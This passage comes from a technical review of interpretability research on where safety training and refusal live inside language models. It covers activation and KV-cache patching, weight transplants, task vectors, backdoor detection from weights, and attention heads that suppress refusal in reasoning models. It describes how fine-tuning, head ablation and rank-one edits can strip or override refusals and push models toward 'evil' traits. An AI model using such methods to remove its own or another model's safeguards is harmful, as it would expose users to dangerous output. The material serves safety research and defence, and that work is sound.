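In the experiment, the effect of patching grew with depth and was largest at the final layer. This suggests that some of the cause lies late in the network, because the fine-tuned model's last layers could produce compliance even from the original model's middle-layer state. But those layers also use attention to read from earlier tokens, whose activations the team didn't patch. If fine-tuning changed how the model processes the request, the late layers could pick up that change and push the answer towards compliance, even if their weights were unchanged.

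A narrower patch would help separate these explanations. Copying only what the last layer's MLP adds to the residual stream would test that component. Swapping the layer's weights would test whether the change in those weights is responsible.

### Evidence that refusal was overridden

The recovery experiments are better evidence for the team's account than the final-layer patch. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. If the fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognise harm, 10 examples would probably have been too few to restore it.

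However, 10 examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse everything. The team checked general ability after recovery with tests such as MMLU, which don't measure refusals of harmless requests. The team also doesn't report how many examples a model without earlier safety training would need. If 10 were enough for that model too, fast recovery wouldn't show that anything from the earlier safety training had survived.

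The team also restored refusals without changing any weights, by starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the main Llama model, this reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Part of the effect must come from ordinary text prediction, because apologies usually lead to refusals. But an apology alone doesn't guarantee a refusal. In a Llama model trained on only 256 safety examples, the same prefix reduced attack success less, from 85.7% to 34.9%. The model with more safety training therefore seems to have kept more of what it learned. Adding the prefix to answers to harmless requests would test whether these refusals still depend on the request being harmful.

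Decoding experiments on other models found that harm recognition survived harmful fine-tuning, both in Zhao and colleagues' work and in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. Together with the recovery results, this makes it more likely that the Llama model's harm recognition was overridden than lost. Probes trained on Guo and colleagues' own models would test this more directly. The evidence so far doesn't show that the override happens in the last layer.

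### A peak in the middle layers

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reached a different conclusion about depth, finding the largest effect in the middle layers. The experiment compared Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset, using the score log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer). Copying activations from the Instruct model into the base model, one layer at a time, raised this score most around layer 8 of 16, while early and late layers had little effect. Patching in random noise or the base model's own activations did almost nothing, and patching from the base model into the Instruct model changed little.

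The weak effect of the late layers is puzzling. If the patch covers every token, copying the last layer's activations should reproduce nearly the whole difference between the models, for the same reason as in the Llama refusal experiment. The Instruct model may barely differ from the base model on this score, in which case the middle-layer patches pushed the base model's score well past the Instruct model's. This is hard to tell because Chaudhury doesn't divide the effects by the gap between the two models.

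The size of the effect also suggests something other than a transferred preference. At layer 9, the average gain was about 160. If this is in natural logarithms and the answers are about 100 tokens long, the patch changed the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about five per token. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a patch that makes all text less likely would also raise the score whenever the rejected answer is longer. The noise control is evidence that the patch doesn't simply damage the model, but reporting the score per token would be a better check.

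The supporting analyses are inconsistent. In a regression, the distance between the models predicted the gain only at layer 8, where a larger distance predicted a smaller gain. Four components of the activations reproduced the full effect, but the paper gives their share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. It also attributes the Instruct model to supervised fine-tuning in the text and to DPO in a figure. The study is therefore weak evidence that preferences are localised in the middle layers, and it doesn't contradict the refusal results, which concern only the first token of an answer.

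### Patching what the model stored about the prompt

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) avoids the final-layer problem by patching only the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that a transformer doesn't have to recompute them as it generates text. In a standard transformer, earlier positions can influence the next token only through this cache. If the recipient uses the donor's cache but computes its answer with its own weights, the researcher can separate changes in how a model processes the prompt from changes in how it produces the answer.

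They used LoRA to train three models, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on 12 separate tasks, and patched in both directions. They tested three amounts of cache: every prompt token except the last, the whole prompt, and the whole prompt plus the answer so far. Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model tests whether the cache is sufficient for the new behaviour. Copying the base model's cache into the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour relies on it. The results mostly fell into two groups:

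| | Behaviour relies on the cache | Behaviour doesn't rely on the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is sufficient | Answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, misalignment, flattery | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Cache is not sufficient | Misalignment in Qwen models when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | Extracting data, parsing sentences, transcribing pronunciation |

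Habits and dispositions thus depended mainly on how the fine-tuned model had processed the prompt, while new skills required the fine-tuned weights during the answer. For example, Qwen2.5 never gave misaligned answers before training on bad medical advice, but gave them 7.2% of the time afterward. The base model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, including the cache for the answer so far. Patched models usually produced coherent text, except mainly in sentence parsing with the base model's full cache, where 17% to 41% of the answers got stuck in repetition.

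To find out which tokens mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time and computed

proximity = D(base) / (D(base) + D(fine-tuned)),

where each D is the average KL divergence between the patched model's next-token probabilities and those of the named model. A value of 0 matches the base model and 1 matches the fine-tuned one. The score rose in jumps at a few tokens, mostly in the system prompt and in the markers around the user's message. The last token of the prompt was especially important for misalignment and flattery. Most of the user's own words made little difference.

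These important tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could attach a behaviour to them whatever the user asked. Their position also fits earlier findings that refusal depended heavily on the markers after the user's message. However, proximity is an imperfect guide to behaviour because it also changes when a patch moves the model away from both the base and the fine-tuned version.

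The pattern depends on how strongly the model was trained. After LoRA training at the standard learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it used the base model's cache for all but the last token of the prompt. At 10⁻⁴, it still answered in German 64% of the time. Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. At the highest rate tested for full fine-tuning, 3 × 10⁻⁵, the fine-tuned model answered in German 97% of the time with the base model's cache, while the base model did so only 21% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache. With this stronger training, the new behaviour arose mostly while the model was producing the answer rather than while it was processing the prompt.

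Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning at a still higher learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. If refusal behaves like answering in German, their fine-tuned Llama model should comply mainly because of changes that act while it writes its answer, which would support their view that the problem is close to the output. The comparison is only suggestive, because their training was much shorter and answering in German is a very different behaviour. Copying the cache between their two models would test this directly.

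The refusals in this experiment were also deliberately trained responses to harmless requests. Loos and Eberle cite evidence on ordinary safety training from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), who reused a base model's cache in its instruction-tuned version. Most of the models they tested became more harmful. In those models, reusing the values, which carry what attention copies from the prompt, damaged safety more than reusing the keys, which help determine where attention reads.

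### The dormant-pathway objection

Like steering, a patch can work through a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch along a single direction instead of replacing a whole activation. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length one gives

h(patched) = h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B)) v.

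Suppose the activations on the two prompts differ along direction d, but no later component uses d. A change along direction e, at right angles to d, would change the output, but the activations along e are the same on both prompts. Neither direction explains why the model answers the prompts differently. Now suppose we patch along v = (d + e)/√2. If the prompts differ by 4 along d, the patch moves the activation by 2 along d and by 2 along e. The movement along e changes the answer, so v appears to be the direction the model uses, even though the patch has used a difference along d to activate a dormant pathway through e.

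Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2's MLP layers along which a patch changes the output by activating a dormant pathway, and they argued that such directions should be common. They also showed that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. An edit like ROME can therefore change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored it, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the fact.

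Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for these illusions also rejects correct explanations. Their example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 to get the output x. The third value carries the signal, so patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. The test repeats the patch using only the part of the patched direction that affects the output, here (0, 0.4, 0.2). This changes the output to only 1.8, so the test classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

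Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the suspicious directions in MLP layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Their reply shows that the test can give false alarms, but not that patches never work through unused pathways.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats the problem more generally. A hidden pathway is anything that is inactive during a model's natural activity but affects its behaviour during an intervention. Such a pathway can be harmless for some purposes. It may not matter if a developer only wants to know whether a patch can make a model refuse, but it does matter if the aim is to explain the model's usual refusals.

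Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often successful patches rely on hidden pathways by planting such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they could be switched off after each patch to see whether the result depended on them. Liu and Chen also used gradient descent to train patching directions that changed the model's choice between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful patches along these trained directions relied mainly on the pathways. Patching directions found by optimisation therefore tend to use a hidden pathway if there is one.

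Patches that replaced a whole activation did much better in unmodified models. The team forced later neurons back into their usual ranges and checked whether the patched answer then lost more support than a typical answer has. This did not happen for any successful full patch in any model or task. The same check detected 80% to 94% of the cases that relied on planted pathways with unusual neuron activity. It detected at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, so it could have missed pathways of that kind.

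These results give some reassurance about the experiments of Guo and colleagues and of Loos and Eberle, which copied whole vectors instead of trained directions. But Liu and Chen patched within one model, so each copied activation was one that the same model produces on another prompt. A patch between models gives the recipient's later layers an activation that its own earlier layers may never produce, and this is more likely the larger the weight change. No one has yet planted hidden pathways to test patches between an original model and its fine-tuned version.

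## Tracing the effect back to particular weights

An activation patch shows where a difference between two models affects the output, but the weights responsible may be elsewhere. For example, the ROME edits changed what later attention layers contributed without changing those layers' own weights. To find out which weight changes matter, researchers can swap weights between the two models.

### Weight patching

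In weight patching, a researcher copies one block of weights, such as a layer's MLP, from the original model into the changed one, reruns the same prompts and measures how much of the old behaviour returns. The formula for the normalised effect is the same as in activation patching.

The effects of separate blocks don't simply sum. Suppose an early block produces a harm signal and a late block turns it into a refusal. Their joint contribution to the refusal margin is the early block's signal strength times the late block's sensitivity. Both numbers are 3 in the original model and 1 after fine-tuning. Other weight changes lowered the margin by another 2, so it fell by (9 − 1) + 2 = 10 in total.

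| Blocks copied from the original | Joint contribution | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Early block | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.2 |
| Late block | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.2 |
| Both | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.8 |

The two blocks' individual scores add up to 0.4, but together the blocks restore 0.8. A researcher who tested blocks one at a time and ignored small effects would miss the two blocks that explain most of the change.

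The opposite transplant gives different scores. Copying either changed block into the original model lowers the joint contribution from 9 to 3, an effect of 0.6. The two single-block scores add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole gap. Single-block scores therefore can't be treated as shares of the cause, and important pairs of blocks need to be tested together.

### Where instruction tuning changes the model

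In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied weights from instruction-tuned Llama models into their base versions, using three pairs of models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They tested six tasks that a program can check, such as writing only in capitals or avoiding commas. No single token shows whether a model is following such an instruction, so they measured activations along a direction inside the model. They computed this direction at a middle-to-late layer by taking the tuned model's average activation with the instruction and subtracting its average without it. They then measured the effect of the copied weights as the share of the gap between the base and tuned models that they closed along this direction.

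On the capitals task, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model did little to improve it. Disabling the early neurons also reduced performance, and restoring them in the base model improved it. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons start the signal and that the heads gather it and pass it on.

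The test may understate the role of attention. For each head, the team copied only the query and output matrices, because several heads can share the same keys and values. The transplant therefore left out any change that training made to the keys and values.

The early neurons also interacted. Disabling a fairly small set of them made the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it. Such effects are hard to find with the shortcut that makes the method affordable. Testing every neuron of the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days on three graphics cards, so the team also estimated each component's effect as

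Σ Δθₚ · ∂F/∂θₚ, divided by the gap between the models,

where Δθₚ is the change in weight p and ∂F/∂θₚ is the base model's sensitivity to that weight. This took 28 seconds. The 1,000 top-ranked neurons overlapped with the exact ranking by 80% in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest. These estimates always add up, so in the example above they would give each block 0.2 and predict 0.4 for the pair.

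None of the six tasks involved a value. A refusal direction could serve as the target in the same way, but the team kept only tasks whose directions could reliably steer the base model, and a subtler value might not have such a direction. The neurons found for one task also restored mainly that task, so finding the weights behind refusal may not help much in finding those behind honesty.

### Transplanting refusal

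Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested refusal by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe one with the same architecture. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B model it came from. The other was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained version of it. They tested only prompts that the safer model refused and the less safe one answered, and checked every answer by hand.

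In the largest test, on the first pair, the transplants produced these refusals:

| Weights copied from RealSafe | Refusals of 100 harmful prompts | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All attention | 8 | 2 |
| All MLPs | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

MLP transplants also produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention transplants in six smaller comparisons across both pairs. This is fairly strong evidence that safety training acted mainly through the MLPs in these models. However, the comparisons don't control for the amount of change, because the MLPs contain several times as many weights as the attention layers. The MLP transplant also transferred many mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, so these weights don't simply encode a preference for avoiding harm.

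The result is compatible with the earlier finding that disabling a few dozen attention heads can stop refusals. Refusal may depend on those heads to move information even if safety training hardly changed them. The changed attention weights may also matter more in combination with the other changed weights, since RealSafe refused all 100 harmful prompts when the team selected them, but the two separate transplants account for only 61 and 8 refusals.

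The team divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers to look for interactions among them. Layers 8–11 alone produced 13 refusals, the most of any block, and layers 16–19 alone produced at most 7. Together, the two blocks produced 29, well above the sum of their separate counts. The team then kept adding whichever block gave the highest count. Refusals rose from 29 to 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last block.

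Zong and colleagues emphasise that six blocks beat all seven, but the difference was only three prompts out of 100. A gap that small could be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at random and the search favours combinations that happened to score well. The result on one set of 30 prompts is more suggestive, since adding the last block lowered the count from 24 to 19. The jump from separate blocks to pairs is better evidence that the blocks interact than the drop from six blocks to seven.

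Random sampling may also explain some of the low scores, because a model that answered a harmful prompt once may refuse it on a second attempt. Copying five whole layers from the beginning, middle or end of RealSafe gave 8 refusals each time, the same as copying all its attention weights. Running the unmodified model again on the same prompts would show how many of those 8 refusals the transplants caused.

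The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches on the smaller prompt sets, but in the Llama pair this block alone produced only 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30. A developer who protected only these layers during later fine-tuning would be relying mostly on results from one pair of models.

### Whether late changes depend on earlier ones

Guo and colleagues traced the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning to the last layer. Even if late layers changed, the change might work only together with changes in earlier layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests this by cutting both models at the same layer and running all four combinations of early and late parts. Let Y(early, late) be the score of the token that the changed model prefers minus the score of the token that the original prefers. The late layers then have two effects:

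Δ(original) = Y(original, changed) − Y(original, original),

Δ(changed) = Y(changed, changed) − Y(changed, original).

The interaction is Δ(changed) − Δ(original). It is zero if the late change works equally well after either model's early layers, and positive if it works better after the changed ones. In the two-block example, restoring the late block adds 0.2 when the early block is damaged and 0.6 when it is intact, so the interaction is 0.4.

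Zhou applied the test to seven released models trained from Llama-3.1-8B, cutting at layer 19 of 32. The test used 1,400 prompts and compared the models at the first token where their answers diverged. The interaction ranged from −0.54 logits in OpenMath2, which specialises in mathematics, to +2.20 in the final version of Tulu, a general chat model. A large effect from the late layers can be almost independent of how training changed the early layers. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the margin by 3.43 logits when run after the original model's early layers and by 3.28 when run after OpenMath2's own.

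General instruction tuning gave a different result. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned model's late layers raised the margin by 2.44 logits when they followed its own early layers, but by only 0.76 when they followed the base model's. Part of this gap comes from the choice of token, since the gap was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements between the models. It stayed positive wherever Zhou split the early layers from the late ones, from 40% of the way through the network to the final layer.

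These released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also used LoRA to train pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary requests for a format, and the other learned invented codes for the same formats. The codes increased the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it rose in all six pairs of runs. In Llama, however, the interaction was still negative in two of the three runs with codes.

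Two models can thus give the same answers even if training has divided the work between their layers differently. If this holds for refusals, copying repaired late layers into a model with damaged early layers may fail, even if the late layers work well in their original model. A backdoor trigger is more like an invented code than a familiar request, so its effects in late layers may depend heavily on changes to earlier ones. Zhou's prompts for the five pairs included safety requests, but the averages combine them with conversation and formatting prompts.

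The test would also improve on the final-layer patch in Guo and colleagues' models because it replaces the activity at every token position, so the late layers can't pick up unpatched information from earlier tokens. If the model still complied when the fine-tuned late layers ran on the output of the safety-trained model's early layers, that would be much better evidence that changes in the late layers cause the compliance.

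### Directions in weight space

Researchers can also treat the entire weight change from fine-tuning as a single vector, called a task vector, which they compute by subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Adding a multiple of this vector to the original weights reproduces some of the effect of training. *Personality Vector* (2025) found that multiples below 1 gave an intermediate level of a personality trait, while multiples above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond the fine-tuned model's level.

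A task vector contains everything that training changed, including the format and length of answers. To isolate a trait, a researcher can fine-tune one copy of the model towards it and another away from it, using similar questions and formats, and subtract the results:

w = θ(dishonest) − θ(honest).

Changes common to both copies cancel out. The cosine between w and a new weight update is then a score for whether the update moves the model towards dishonesty.

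In a toy model with two weights, suppose dishonest training changes the weights by (3, 2) and honest training changes them by (3, −2), where the shared 3 comes from learning the answer format. Subtracting the honest update from the dishonest one gives w = (0, 4). A third update, (6, 1), mostly teaches the same format. Its cosine with the dishonest task vector is 0.91, which might suggest dishonesty, but its cosine with w is only 0.16. In a real model, the researcher would compare the cosine with w to those of several harmless fine-tunes, because even unrelated updates may share some components.

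Such a direction can control a trait. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive weight directions as a baseline for its own method. Adding the direction for "evil" raised the "evil" score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0 to 90.7 out of 100, and of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0 to 65.6. However, adding the direction for hallucination also cut Llama's accuracy on a mathematics test from 77.1% to 36.1%, so a monitor based on that direction might flag an update that only damages arithmetic.

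A low score can't rule out a trait either, because different weight changes can produce it. Perin and colleagues' own method makes a rank-one edit from a steering vector without any fine-tuning. If a weight matrix has the decomposition W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with the strengths σᵢ in descending order, they add a multiple of

s (Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ)ᵀ,

where s is the steering vector scaled to length one and μ is the matrix's average input. The signs ensure that a typical input pushes the output towards s. Editing only the attention output matrices in this way raised Llama's "evil" score to 63.3 and left its general knowledge score unchanged. Nothing in the method makes such an edit resemble the weight changes that fine-tuning on cruel answers would produce.

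*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the same persona directions from the weight gradients instead had no effect. Blocking a direction in the weight updates evidently doesn't stop training from producing activity along it, so a score in weight space can't replace a measurement of the model's activations.

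### Detecting and reversing edits from the weights

An auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for can start from the weight difference between two models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decomposed this difference for each matrix to find the main directions that training added to the matrix's output. They took the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, recorded the range of activity along them in ordinary chats, and flagged any prompt that produced activity outside that range. Across nine setups, this method caught 93% to 100% of prompts with backdoor triggers and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of harmless prompts.

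The method suits backdoors because they stay inactive in ordinary use. If fine-tuning made a model slightly less honest in every conversation, the altered activity would fall within the usual range from the start. Inspecting the directions may work better for such changes. Zhong and Raghunathan inspected the directions in released models and found training priorities that included Chinese ideological content and the use of emojis.

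*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a detector that needs no prompts. In three small models, LoRA updates with a planted backdoor concentrated more of their strength in a few components than harmless updates did, and this difference separated the two groups cleanly. The detector needed 400 harmless updates per model for calibration. It can flag an update as unusual but cannot identify which behaviour the update changed.

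A rank-one edit is easier to identify. If the original matrix W is available, subtracting it from the edited matrix W + uvᵀ gives the edit, uvᵀ. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered the edited answer without W. They trained one layer of the model so that, with the edited matrix in place, the model would output the new answer in response to a fixed, meaningless input. After training on 600 factual edits, the model output the new answer for 88% to 99% of edits not used in training, depending on the model and editing method.

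To reverse edits, they decomposed the edited matrix and removed its strongest components, since an edit that forces a new answer tends to dominate them. Removing 10 to 15 components restored the original next token in up to 94% of cases in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. They chose the best number of components to remove after seeing the results, but nearby numbers worked about as well.

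The same procedure can help detect an edit. As the team removed more components, GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations of an unrelated text if the matrix had been edited and 1.37 if it hadn't. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36.

These techniques may well work on the moral edits in *CounterMoral*, which resemble factual ones. But an edit that strengthens refusal across every layer has no single new answer to recover, and ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over many more components. A search that found no dominant component would therefore be weak evidence that a model's values are unchanged.

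### Where to edit and where a behaviour is located

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used causal tracing to choose which layer ROME edits, on the assumption that a fact is best changed at the layer where the model recalls it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well a ROME edit worked there.

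The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when success was less uniform. Hase and colleagues tried fine-tuning one or five layers, and erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

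Some of the mismatch may come from tracing itself. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded. The mismatch also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation across layers between average tracing effect and average editing success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. Tracing can sometimes find a layer that works well on average, even if it can't find the best layer for each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work confirmed Hase and colleagues' finding in more models, and it uses gradients rather than tracing to choose layers.

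The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is also unreliable. Wang and Veitch showed this for truthfulness, which is closer to a value than a single fact is, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They used probes to select the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers at these heads made the model more truthful, but doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seemed to be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

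The contrast disappeared when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Trained edits at random heads often worked as well as those at the selected heads, and nearly as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, editing a single head matched training all the output matrices in 5 cases, and none of those 5 heads scored well with a probe. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

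Restoring a value-related behaviour therefore doesn't show which weights caused its loss. For example, the rank-one edit that restored refusals in the Dolphin models doesn't show that Dolphin's fine-tuning had damaged the matrices that the edit changed. A weight transplant is a better test of the cause because it copies weights that training produced, instead of searching for any change that works. However, the transplanted weights may only compensate for damage elsewhere, so the researcher should also copy the changed weights into the original model. Both results should then be compared with transplants of randomly chosen weights of the same number and type.

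## Tracing safety decisions through written reasoning

Most of the tests so far measured refusal at the end of the prompt or at the first token of the answer. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which can be thousands of tokens long. The decision to refuse could form before the reasoning starts, at some sentence within it, or when the model starts its answer. Researchers therefore have to search across token positions as well as layers.

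Researchers score refusal at every token, find where the score changes, and identify which attention heads cause the change there. They then disable those heads to see whether the answer changes. To compare two models, a researcher should run both on the same reasoning text, because if each model wrote its own, a difference in scores could come from the text rather than the weights.

### The refusal cliff

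*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* used this procedure on open reasoning models. Some learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and others through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger model's reasoning.

The team trained a linear probe on the last layer's activation at the final token before the answer. The positive examples were harmful requests that the model had refused, and the negative ones were harmless requests with ordinary answers. With 256 examples, the probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out data. The team then applied it at every token and called its output the refusal score.

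On harmful prompts, the score in poorly aligned models rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in safer models from the same family. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. The safer models Phi-4 and Qwen3 showed little or no drop. The team concluded that the poorly aligned models detect the harm and move towards refusing, until something suppresses the refusal at the end.

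When the team cut the reasoning short and made the models answer immediately, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

### Heads that suppress refusal

The closing markers are the same in every conversation, so information about the request can reach them only through attention. The team therefore applied the probe to each attention head's output separately at the position of the drop. This measures the head's contribution, as described in the section on attention, along the probe's direction. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal.

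The team then set these heads' outputs to zero and rescaled the result to keep its length stable. Disabling about 3% of heads brought attack success below 10%. It is unclear from the paper whether the 3% refers to all heads or only to the suppressing ones. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 3% of all heads would be about 31 of 1,024.

This is better evidence of a cause than the drop itself, but the reported tests used only harmful prompts. A model that refused everything, or one too damaged to give useful instructions, would also score below 10%. The team avoided disabling more heads during text generation because that can make the output collapse.

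Disabling random heads from the same layers would help rule out general damage. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used this control to study why models refuse less when they must answer with a single letter. Disabling the heads that promote the answer letter raised a measure of refusal probability from under 0.01 to about 0.05 in a Llama model. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers barely changed it.

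### Choosing training data by the size of the drop

The team also used the drop to select examples for safety training. For each of 40,000 examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau score, then fine-tuned two distilled models on the examples with the largest differences. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

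| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, Llama | JailbreakBench, Qwen | WildJailbreak, Llama | WildJailbreak, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Chosen by a language model | about 5,600 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Whole pool | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The paper gives the selected share as 1.7% in the abstract and 1.3% in the introduction. The abstract's figure is correct, since 700 of 40,000 is 1.75%.

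The comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random. Guo and colleagues restored refusals in their Llama model with just 10 safety examples, so 700 random ones might have worked nearly as well. The result shows that a small amount of data can repair these models, but not that the size of the drop is a good way to choose the data.

### Whether one probe can read every position

The probe was trained on final tokens, and it may measure something else in the middle of the reasoning. Its two training classes differed in topic as well as outcome. At the final token, the score must reflect more than topic, because it falls when the model is about to answer a harmful request. Earlier in the reasoning, a sentence about explosives might score high just because of its topic. The plateau would then reflect recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse, a distinction drawn by Zhao and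 colleagues. That would also explain why safe and unsafe models reach a similar plateau.

The choice of layer adds to the problem, because the last layer's activation mainly determines the next token. At the final marker, that token begins the answer, so the difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" should be prominent. In the middle of a sentence, the next token may be a word like "the", which can appear in both refusals and compliant answers.

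Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, also used the last layer. To reduce the influence of topic, they compared refused with answered requests separately for harmful and harmless prompts. They also recomputed the class averages at each of 100 relative positions in the reasoning, so they didn't have to assume that one direction works at every position. They then used these averages to calculate the signal-to-noise ratio used earlier for steering vectors. In models from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families, the ratio was high at the first reasoning token, fell through the middle and rose again at the end, a pattern very different from a plateau followed by a drop.

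The two results may be compatible. A model could represent the harmfulness of a request throughout its reasoning, even if its activity midway through is a poor guide to whether it will refuse. A low ratio also doesn't show that the decision disappears, because chains of thought may be on different subjects at the halfway point, such as a legal question or punctuation, and this variation lowers the ratio even if the difference between the averages stays the same. The models also differ, since the clearest drops appeared in distilled models.

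In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) extracted a safety direction from Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched off, then used it to score each step with reasoning switched on. This assumes that the direction means the same thing in both modes, though they acknowledge that the two modes may represent safety differently. When they inserted a flawed step halfway through the reasoning, the score shifted for several further steps in cases where such errors could change the answer, but only slightly and briefly in cases where the model ignored them. The direction therefore picks up something relevant during reasoning, but this doesn't establish that it means the same thing as it does with reasoning off.

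To compare an original and a changed model, it would be safer to train a separate probe for each stage of the reasoning in each model, since one direction may not work at every position or in both models. The training prompts would all be harmful, with some refused and some answered.

### How early the outcome is settled

Ri and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's activity at the first reasoning token alone. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, while a classifier that saw only the word itself performed near chance. The model's activity thus predicts the outcome before the model has written out its reasoning. The reasoning may still affect the outcome, because some requests are plainly harmful and a model that reasoned carefully about them would reach the same conclusion every time.

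Resampling tests this more directly. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four models write five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. They scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, and measured how much the scores varied with and without the reasoning held fixed.

| Model | Standard deviation given the prompt | Standard deviation given the prompt and reasoning |
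|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

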